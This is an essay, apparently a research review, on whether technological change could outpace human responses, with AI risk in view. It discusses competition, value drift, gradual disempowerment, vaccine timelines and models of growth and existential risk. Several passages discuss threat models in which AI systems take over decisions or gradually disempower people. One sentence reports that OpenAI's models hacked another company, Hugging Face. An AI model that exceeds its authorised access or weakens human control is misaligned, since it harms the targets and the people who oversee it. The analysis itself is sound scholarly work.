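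Heilbroner gives two main causes for the order. Inventors can use only what people already know, and they need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered toy in Roman times, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until ironworkers could cast large cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

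Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the question, and he did not think the order of inventions determined how people would live. A society with computers would need technicians and bureaucrats, he wrote, but either capitalists or commissars might run it. Incentives also affect which inventions people adopt. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the method became established in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

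He concluded that technology seems to drive history mainly in a particular period, when markets and science have sped up technical change and the means of controlling it are "still rudimentary". People could end that period by building better institutions. Even if technologies had to develop in a fixed order, people could still decide how quickly to develop them, which was the choice Polanyi cared about most.

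Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, distinguishes choosing a change from adapting to it. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders soon bought their own, because with snowmobiles they could round up the reindeer in a single operation instead of staying close to them all winter. Without that contact the tame animals went wild. They also had fewer calves, possibly because the roundups strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and eventually gave up herding. A society of near equals quickly divided into winners and losers, though nobody had chosen that outcome.

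Winner reports that many writers of the time feared faster innovation would leave societies adrift among unintended consequences. People can't organise against a change until they know it will hurt them, and by then they can often only ask for compensation. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have gone. It resembles the speed argument, but he did not think speed was the underlying problem. Philosophers had known for centuries that actions have unpredictable results. He also thought many problems would remain if invention stopped, because people would still live among machines and systems they had not chosen.

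The snowmobile partly supports both views. If it had spread over sixty years, some families would have kept tame herds long enough for their neighbours to compare the two ways of working. But anyone who kept a dog sled would have spent those sixty years competing with faster herders.

### Selection by competition

Later historians and sociologists criticised writers like Ellul and Winner for treating technology as if it acted by itself. When they studied closely how people developed bicycles or aeroplanes, they found that inventors had rival ideas, hit dead ends and made decisions that could have gone differently. Dafoe thinks these scholars were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the long-run patterns. Researchers tend to find choice when they study single decisions and trends that hardly anyone seems able to alter when they study centuries.

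In 2015 Dafoe proposed that competition could produce such trends without any mysterious force. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore the new ways of living that a technology makes possible, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. Over time, the ways of living that survive are those that compete well, whatever people intended.

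Faster growth can shorten the time for which people can safely refuse a technology, even if they notice everything promptly and know exactly what they want. Suppose a community adopts a productive technology that its neighbours dislike and refuse. It starts with a tenth of the region's wealth and grows by 2% a year, while the neighbours grow by 1%. After about 223 years, it will be as rich as all of them together. If the growth rates are 20% and 10%, this will take only about 25 years.

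Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms and contact with foreigners for more than two centuries. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese lost the technology, since they still had matchlock guns, but their weapons did fall far behind Western ones. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within 15 years reformers had overthrown the shogunate, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The shoguns had made a real choice, and it held for generations, partly because the sea protected Japan in a way that a country on the Asian steppe would not have been protected, but it could last only until a stronger power decided to interfere.

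Competition also affects people who never fight, because their governments imagine defeat and change course in advance. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology to avoid attack or coercion.

The mechanism has limits. It acts only on what makes a group richer or stronger, so people remain free to shape much of what they care about, such as how their music sounds. It also weakens when rivals can agree on rules for everyone, as governments did over CFCs. Dafoe himself thinks that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, and that the character and ideas of a few individuals can matter enormously in a crisis. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different ways, as evidence that people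 had more workable options than one might assume. The essay leaves open how far these cases apply to the modern era, when societies are in much closer contact.

Competition does not reliably favour what is good for people, either. Dafoe notes that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the adoption of farming and stayed low until the Industrial Revolution. Farmers still displaced foragers across most of the world. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so lack of time can hardly explain why it turned out badly for so many people.

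### Hanson on descendants with other values

Even if people could choose their technology, they might not be able to choose what later generations value. Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that the human future was never going to match present values, with or without AI.

1. People are culturally very plastic, so they can grow up to hold a wide range of values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
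3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, people's descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They may even live alongside the people whose values they have abandoned, and have more power than them.

An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years. At fifty times that pace, it would double in about five months, and someone with 60 years left to live would see as much change as the present rate would bring in 3,000 years. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, Hanson similarly describes people living through thousands of years of change if AI came to dominate the economy.

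Anthropologists have plenty of evidence for the first premise. The second is vaguer, because there is no agreed way to measure how much two cultures differ. The British economy grew much faster after the Second World War than during industrialisation, but it would be hard to show that British values changed faster by the same factor. The third premise extrapolates from a few examples, chiefly the jumps in growth after farming and industry began. The conclusion that values will drift a long way is therefore more secure than any estimate of when they will.

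Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in an essay on the fear of AI as an alien "other". Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the values of the present would horrify ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers if they had time to reflect. He also rejects Hanson's test of asking whether people today are glad that the Greeks did not make later generations more Greek, because almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their own values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be equally glad that nobody had stopped them from coming into existence.

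Carlsmith thinks it better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery. If argument could have convinced him that it was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Such change is progress even for those who would have opposed it at first. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, people today should expect to find the values of the distant future horrifying even after fully understanding them, and anyone who cares about that future has a reason to want more control over it. Carlsmith is uneasy about this, because people who tried to control their descendants' values could do great harm, and he wants to leave room for moral progress.

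Other critics reply that human descendants, however strange, would have more in common with people today than AI systems would. Hanson complains that they cannot really explain why. Dafoe offers part of an explanation when he discusses bargaining. People share a biological background, can often read one another's faces and want a fairly limited range of things, whereas an AI system's goals could be very different. Human descendants would also need air, food and somewhere to raise children, so they would have a reason to keep the earth habitable. This makes extinction less likely, but the drift could still do harm, since people with the same biology have enslaved one another.

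Hanson is less worried about differences in values because he does not think shared values keep the peace. He thinks working adults don't band together to kill the retired and take their property mainly because they fear legal punishment, social disapproval and becoming the next victims. Carlsmith doubts such incentives would still protect people if AI systems held most of the hard power. The same doubt applies to human descendants who became vastly more powerful than their elders, and Hanson accepts that nobody can be sure property rights would survive such rapid cultural change.

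Slow change can shift values as much as fast change, but the people who would have been offended are dead by then. If the same shift happens within a lifetime, they have to live with the result. That may be worse for them, but they can still object, vote and bargain.

### What kept the past tolerable

Hanson grants that people have benefited from change overall, but adds that "maybe we just got lucky". Besides luck, three things may explain why undirected or half-directed change did not turn out worse. People may have steered it deliberately, they may have corrected errors locally, or powerful institutions may have needed ordinary people's labour and consent.

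People have rarely steered whole societies deliberately. Governments averted particular dangers, such as the loss of the ozone layer, and planned schools and sewers. But nobody planned the rise in British wages after 1840 or the fall in family size later in the century. Removing dangers one at a time may be enough to keep a society safe, but it is different from choosing the society's direction.

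Local correction has happened far more often. A court orders a factory to pay for an injury, a doctor stops prescribing a drug that makes patients ill, or a town copies its neighbour's water filter. This takes no plan for civilisation, but people must notice the harm while it is still small enough to repair, so fast change threatens this safeguard more directly than any other. Local correction has also always worked better for people with money and a vote than for people like the handloom weavers.

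*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the most weight on institutions' dependence on people. American consumers account for about 70% of their country's spending, and workers have received around 60% of its output for over a century, so businesses have had to deal with people as both customers and staff. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. The spread of harmful ideas was limited too, because a creed that destroyed its followers lost the people who spread it.

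If this is right, technological change could be tolerable without anyone directing it. An inventor might care only about profit and a king only about conquest, but both would still need many healthy, skilled people who were at least partly willing to cooperate.

The evidence for this includes "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, tend to be less accountable to them. There are exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that may have helped to create them. Pensioners also do well in many rich countries although few of them work, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old.

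Depending on people's labour does little by itself to protect them. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally, and British mill owners overworked the children they needed. Labour protected people mainly when they could withhold it, by striking, leaving or refusing to fight. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have often produced abhorrent results, but argue that reliance on people at least limited how bad those results could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

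They fear that AI could remove this limit without any sudden leap in its abilities. Companies replace staff with cheaper machines to keep up with competitors, and governments do so to keep up with rival states. A commenter on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* imagined a board that asks its chief executive to consult an AI assistant. Whenever the executive overrules the assistant and turns out to be wrong, shareholders trust the assistant a little more. If the share of important decisions that people make shrank by 2% a year, it would fall to 13% after a century without any single year seeming like a turning point.

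Attempts to protect people in one part of society can weaken them in another. A government might tax the profits of AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People could then buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fast change would make all this worse, because regulators would fall further behind and people would have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness many have learned towards spam and addictive social media. But their argument also applies to slow change. Slow change that ended institutions' dependence on people could damage human control more than fast change that did not.

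*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination is questionable because people losing income and influence might rebel while they still could, or they might become too poor to buy what the new machines produced, which could slow investment in better ones.

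### The twentieth century over a thousand years

Imagine that the inventions of the twentieth century had arrived in the same order, starting in 1900, but with every gap between them ten times as long. People would still live, vote and argue at their usual speed.

| Event | Actual year | Year in the slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol goes on sale | 1923 | 2130 |
| Discovery of penicillin | 1928 | 2180 |
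| Discovery of nuclear fission | 1938 | 2280 |
| First atomic bomb | 1945 | 2350 |
| First practical solar cell | 1954 | 2440 |
| US approval of the contraceptive pill | 1960 | 2500 |

Leaded petrol is one of the best cases for the speed argument. If it had taken 150 years instead of 15 to win most of the American market, researchers could have followed people from birth to old age while it was still spreading, and governments would have had a much better chance of choosing another way to prevent engine knocking. But the manufacturer would also have had longer to defend its product, so even in this case a better choice would have been likely but not certain.

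With more time, people might also have built different cities. A council deciding whether to tear up its tramlines could have visited a suburb that had depended on cars for decades and asked residents how they liked it. Some councils would still have chosen cars, but they would have known more about the consequences. Rivalry between countries put little pressure on this decision, so a slower pace could have given people more control.

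Nuclear weapons are harder to judge. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb. With 65 years instead, governments could have tried to negotiate a ban before anyone had a weapon. They could also have started secret programmes and kept them going for fear of one another, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict, and the world might have ended up with five arsenals at once. Extra time would have helped only if the rivals had used it to reach an agreement they trusted.

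The slow version could easily be worse for the climate. If carbon dioxide emissions followed the same upward curve over ten times as many years, people would burn ten times as much coal, oil and gas in total, assuming supplies lasted. The oceans would have longer to absorb some of the carbon dioxide, but practical solar cells would not exist until 2440. Arrhenius had published his calculation by 1900, so people would have had centuries of warning. But to avoid severe warming, they would have had to give up cheap fuel long before they had a good substitute, which is a lot to expect given how they responded to the warnings they actually received.

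Penicillin came into wide use in the 1940s. In the slow version, it would not do so until around 2350, and people in some twenty generations would go on dying of infections it could have cured. Few people would choose to wait that long. In the speed argument, human choice is the main protection against a bad future, but in this case people would have chosen to go faster.

The contraceptive pill raises the question of whose choice should count. Many voters of 1900 would have rejected it and the changes in family life it helped bring about, while many of their great-grandchildren were glad of both. If the same technological changes had been spread over a thousand years, about forty generations would have had a say instead of four. Each generation would have had more time to consider each invention but less influence over where the inventions led overall.

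None of these inventions ended employers' need for workers or governments' need for taxpayers, so people would have kept that protection whether change was fast or slow. Suppose, however, that the last three centuries of the slow version also brought machines that could do almost every job. People would have had time to secure a legal right to an income while they could still go on strike for it. But each generation would have grown up with slightly less influence than its parents, and might have thought that normal.

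## Whether human responses speed up as well

Spreading a century of inventions over a thousand years would give people more time to respond to each one. But the tools that speed up change may also help people respond faster, so that they need less time. The telegraph made crises move faster, but it also let foreign ministers hear of them the same day. Biologists who can alter a virus more quickly can usually design a vaccine more quickly too. This is the strongest general reply to the speed argument because people lose nothing, however fast change becomes, if harms and responses speed up equally.

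Human responses may not speed up as much as technology does, because a response takes several steps. Someone has to notice the harm and work out its cause. The people affected, or their governments, then have to agree on what to do. Often a legislature must pass a law, and somebody must build something.

### The slowest step

Suppose a harm doubles every two years and people take ten years to respond, spending six years noticing and understanding it and four agreeing, legislating and building. The harm doubles five times before the response takes effect, growing 32-fold. Now suppose the harm grows ten times faster, doubling about every ten weeks, and better tools make noticing and understanding ten times faster but leave the other steps unchanged. The response then takes 4.6 years, during which the harm doubles 23 times and grows about eight-million-fold. Even if people noticed and understood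 the harm instantly, it would still double 20 times.

Few real harms could grow that much, but the arithmetic shows why average improvements are misleading. Computer engineers call the principle Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot be split among processors limits how fast the whole program can run.

Machines can probably speed up noticing a problem more than any other stage of the response. Software can scan hospital records or sewage for signs of a new disease every day. Understanding the problem is harder to speed up when the evidence takes time to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more, from learning by waiting, which comes with the passage of time. Wider use of a drug soon reveals its rare side effects, but it can't reveal within one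 year how the drug affects people after twenty years.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model how a regulator should act without knowing what companies know. They show that if both kinds of learning matter and a technology cannot be withdrawn once it has spread, the regulator should cap how much companies can expand it in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, no other policy gives a better result in the worst case. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which is easier for a single drug than for software that anyone can copy.

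Legislatures can act quickly. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Officials had already drafted much of it for an influenza pandemic. As with the Factory Acts, most of the delay in passing laws comes from reaching agreement, so drafting them faster would barely reduce it.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna had an authorised vaccine 342 days later.

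| Step | Finished in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 |
| Making a first batch and injecting the first volunteer | 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for the main one | 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the first results | 16 November | 112 |
| Final checks and US authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December. The previous record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

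The design took two days because researchers had done most of the work earlier. They had studied MERS, a related virus, and learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna's vaccine also uses messenger RNA, genetic instructions that cells use to make the protein, so the company could adapt it to a new virus largely by changing the sequence.

Money shortened other steps. Companies usually wait for one trial's results before paying for the next, and they wait for the final results before building factories. In 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk, so companies could plan trials and start production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators also reviewed the data as it came in.

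No one found a way to make the immune system respond faster. Volunteers received two doses of Moderna's vaccine four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for some of the roughly 30,000 people in the trial to catch the virus. The first results were based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. American regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. The surge in infections that autumn brought the results sooner, so in this one respect a faster epidemic sped up the response. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved more time, but governments did not allow it to test these first vaccines.

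An instant design would have saved two of the 342 days. Better tools might have helped more in the early trials, for instance in choosing the dose, but most of the time was spent waiting for bodies to react and for people to fall ill.

Many people still had to wait for a vaccine after the first ones were authorised. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than a tenth of those in low-income countries had. Even so, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year of use.

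Vaccines alone could not have kept pace with the virus. Even if infections had doubled only once a week, they would have doubled about 49 times in 342 days, which is impossible in a world of eight billion people. Lockdowns, masks and cancelled visits were crude measures, but people could adopt them within days, and they slowed the virus while the trials ran. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Its plan relies heavily on preparing in advance prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses.

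### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that responses will fall behind. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, so total effort would rise sharply once the two were about equal.

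To show what such a decade would be like, they ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a single year. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. After that, the world has more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

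The missile crisis is their best example, because there is evidence that time changed the outcome. Kennedy and his advisers spent six days in secret deciding how to respond to the missiles in Cuba. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, but they settled on a naval blockade. Had events moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 14 hours. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

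If everything sped up together, the same history would happen sooner. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which technology develops at its actual speed from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People face the same number of inventions with a tenth of the time to think, talk and learn. Many institutions also run on rigid schedules, such as fixed terms between elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but the speed of human brains would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions.

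The compressed history is exaggerated in places. Soviet ships needed weeks to carry missiles across the Atlantic, and faster invention would not have cut that to days. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be quickest in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. These slow steps delay some dangers as well as the remedies. A government with a new weapon design still has to find the materials, build a factory and test the result, which gives its rivals time to respond.

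Dangers that consist of information can spread without factories. An attacker can copy a hacking program in seconds, but its victims may need months to repair every machine. The analogy of people who are awake for a tenth of the day therefore fits well if most new dangers are software, but less well if they require factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare, for example by building AI tools for negotiation and removing rules that would stop governments from using them, but they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

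### Growth and total risk

Faster growth might make people safer in the long run even if it made some years more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic model of this in 2020 and later developed it with Philip Trammell. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add up the hazard rate over all future years to get the cumulative risk, X. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is then

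e^(−X)

A century at a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe gives X = 0.1 and a 90% chance of survival. Getting through the same stage of technology in fifty years would give X = 0.05 and a 95% chance. When the danger comes from having certain technologies, moving through that stage faster reduces the total risk. Stopping there is the worst choice, because even a small hazard makes catastrophe certain if it continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

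This helps only if later technology is safer. To explain why it might be, they let people pay for safety:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here δ is the hazard rate, δ̄ is a constant, A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for disease monitoring, say, or by banning a profitable but risky process. The exponent α measures how much technology raises the danger, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. (Aschenbrenner's original version tied the danger to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is what drives the worst risks, an objection that Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his paper covers.)

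In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves. That alone would cut the hazard to a quarter, so together with the doubling from technology, the hazard falls to half its original level. As long as β is larger than α, a growing economy can therefore always reduce the hazard without anyone becoming poorer.

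As people get richer, they also become more willing to pay for safety. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much values an additional pound a little over a third as highly. Richer people also have more to lose, because their lives are more comfortable. At first people spend nothing on safety and the hazard rises, but later they spend more and more and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

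The numbers chosen for the example put today's hazard at about 0.1% a year and its peak about 25 years from now. The chance of survival is then about 65%. A sudden jump of ten years in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points, so speed has a small benefit in the model.

The safety in this example is also expensive. At the model's long-run rates, consumption could grow by 2% a year but grows by only 0.8%, and the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. After two centuries at those rates, people would consume five times as much as at the start but give up nine-tenths of what they could have had. By comparison, spending to limit deaths from Covid-19 came to about 4% of national income, according to a figure cited in a paper on catastrophic risk by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister (Australian Treasury, 2026).

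### Where faster growth adds risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Technology raises the hazard in proportion to its level, A, while laws and habits reduce it on a fixed schedule, dividing it by (1 + t)² after t years. If A grows like the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, in which institutions keep their old pace, has the same structure.

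The result also changes if the danger comes from developing technologies, such as a laboratory accident during a new experiment, rather than from having them. The hazard equation then gains a factor v^ζ, where v is the speed of technological development. If ζ is 1 and people take no extra precautions, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles.

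In these terms, the speed argument is that ζ is greater than 1. For example, two dangerous inventions in the same year would be more than twice as bad as one if the same few officials had to deal with both. Nobody has measured ζ. Good policy could make acceleration safe even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because people who faced more danger at once would take more care. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation overstates this benefit. The equation fits precautions that cover many dangers together, such as testing sewage for new diseases, but not safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

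The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". It also recognises that the safest rate can have an upper limit, because faster growth increases the risk of the transition if hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The business newsletter 2PM quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) but still urges its readers to outrun risk, which is much bolder advice than the model supports.

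The 2024 model's most doubtful assumption is that a planner knows the hazard, weighs it correctly and adjusts spending at once, so the response lag is zero. Leigh explains why real governments do worse. Future people have the most to lose but cannot vote. Each country hopes that others will pay for safety, and companies profit more from new abilities than from safeguards. A minister who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. These are all problems of agreement, which better technology does not remove. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that if powerful AI systems with fixed values took over decisions before anyone recognised the danger, the safety spending might never come.

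Slowing down does not guarantee a better response either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach each milestone no more than a year late. In the paper's numerical example, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final system 57-fold, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months available even if all the company's computers worked on it. If the research were less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no policy could meet both conditions. The inputs are forecasters' judgements rather than measurements, but in general extra time protects people only in proportion to what they can learn or build in it.

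### The encryption scare of December 2026

People recently had to respond quickly when AI weakened a technology that contains no AI. Encryption protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

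Replacements already existed, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used methods. The US standards institute, NIST, invited proposals for new methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. By the time AI found the flaws, people had spent about thirty years noticing the problem, understanding it and agreeing on replacements, and mainly had to install them.

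The National Security Agency and large technology companies moved quickly to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. In advice of 2 December, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Its existing rules already set a deadline of 1 January, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they set no common date. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

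This is good evidence that a prepared response can speed up, but the companies have only announced the last step. Earlier replacements took far longer. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Old equipment in factories, hospitals and satellites is often hard to update. Organisations that hurry may also make mistakes.

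Outsiders also cannot judge how narrowly disaster was avoided. Cloudflare head Matthew Prince, who received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older cryptographic methods, is affected. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

It is already too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they can break the encryption. If someone copied an encrypted medical record this year and can break its encryption in ten years, a hospital that switches to stronger encryption in 2027 cannot protect that copy. If the record needs to stay private for longer than those ten years, the patient permanently loses control of it.

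Luck also helped, because the world's preparations for quantum computers happened to work against AI too. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people were already switching to new ones, provided that AI didn't defeat all the hard problems at once. That month Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Testing found the flaw before anyone adopted HAWK, as it should, and no production system was affected. But the flaw shows that replacements can fail too, and Otto describes the ability to change methods quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one method.

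The companies that found the December weaknesses also wanted to fix them. A hostile government that found them might have kept them secret. Nobody else would then have begun to respond, and faster discovery would have helped only the attacker.

### When responses keep pace

The vaccine makers and the engineers replacing encryption had both finished the slowest research before their emergencies began. The vaccine makers had prepared for a related danger, MERS, and the engineers had prepared for quantum computers. People can therefore prepare without predicting exactly what will happen, if they are roughly right about the kind of harm. By contrast, nobody had a replacement for coal ready when scientists realised how much damage burning it could do, and it took decades to make solar power cheap.

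Responses also slow down as more people have to act. Two companies can set their own deadlines, and one regulator can authorise a vaccine, but protecting everyone takes the cooperation of thousands of organisations or billions of patients. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies signed a letter warning hospitals, water utilities and others that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies added that AI already gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But having the tools is not enough. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its own models from hacking another company, Hugging Face, in July.

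A government could save time by consulting fewer people. Someone would still control events, but most people would have less say in them, which is part of the concern behind the speed argument. Kennedy could decide on a blockade with a dozen or so advisers because the crisis left no time for a public debate, but few people would want to settle the future of work or the family that way.

Machines can take over steps that have a clear test of success, such as finding a flaw in a program and checking that the repair works. People can delegate even the final decision if they can say in advance what should trigger it, as they do with trading halts. They cannot do this when they disagree about what to aim for. An AI system could draft a hundred treaties in an afternoon, but each government would still have to decide which it could accept and whether it trusted the other governments to comply.

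## What the historical record does to the argument about AI

AI Impacts gives the overgeneralisation objection one sentence in its list of counterarguments. Written out in full, it has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If the speed argument is sound, it applies equally to earlier technologies that changed the world quickly, such as railways, CFCs and computerised trading.
2. None of those technologies ended human control.
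3. So the speed argument is unsound, or at best weak.

The first premise is only partly true. If the argument is applied to railways instead of AI, one of its claims is false, because railway building never moved so fast that people played almost no part in it. Parliament had to pass an Act for each new British line. A defender of the argument can therefore accept the reasoning but deny that railways met its conditions. An AI researcher who replied to Grace and Young takes roughly this view. The researcher called the speed argument obviously true in one sense, but placed the existential danger only at the extreme end of a spectrum. The same researcher dismissed a related argument, that AI magnifies the harm people do to one another, because it would apply equally to electricity.

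The second premise is true of humanity as a whole, though many weavers permanently lost their trade and several governments briefly lost control of events. The premise needs the words "so far", because nuclear weapons still exist and the climate is still warming. It would also be trivially true if nobody had ever steered technological change.

The conclusion goes too far if "unsound" means that a single harmless episode refutes the argument. The speed argument is that events could move too fast for people to keep up and that the future would then probably be bad, and claims like these can be true despite some counterexamples. Whether the record makes the argument weak depends on how many episodes there have been and how much risk the argument implies for each.

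### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every episode of fast technological change carries the same chance, p, of a permanent loss of control. The chance of getting through n episodes without losing control permanently is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares per-episode risks of 5% and 0.1%.

| Episodes without loss | Chance of this record at 5% | Chance of this record at 0.1% | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
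|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 95% | 12 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 150 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would give the lower one a 62% chance of being right after ten clean episodes and a 93% chance after fifty. Someone who began by thinking the higher figure, 5%, nine times as likely as the lower would give it an 84% chance after ten episodes and a 42% chance after fifty. Ten clean episodes should therefore change people's views only slightly, and fifty should change them considerably.

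The historical record does refute the bolder claim that fast technological change, as a general rule, probably ends human control. If each episode of fast change had an even chance of ending it, humans would keep control through ten episodes only about once in 1,000 tries.

The historical record does little to separate small risks from very small ones. Fifty episodes without a permanent loss of control favour a risk of 0.1% per episode over one of 0.5% by only 1.2 to 1, yet another fifty episodes at 0.5% would carry a 22% chance of such a loss. A person can therefore accept everything in the record and still worry about that cumulative risk.

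### Counting the episodes

There is no agreed count of episodes to put into this formula. The mechanical spindle, the power loom and the steam engine could count as three episodes or as parts of one, industrialisation. Fink and his colleagues measured the spread of 31 technologies, which would make a sizeable record, but many of them, such as successive generations of mobile phone network, never threatened anyone's control of anything. Counting each technology separately in each country would give thousands of episodes, and counting every very short crash in share prices would add many thousands more. Such large counts would prove little, because no one thinks a 25-millisecond fall in one share could have ended human control.

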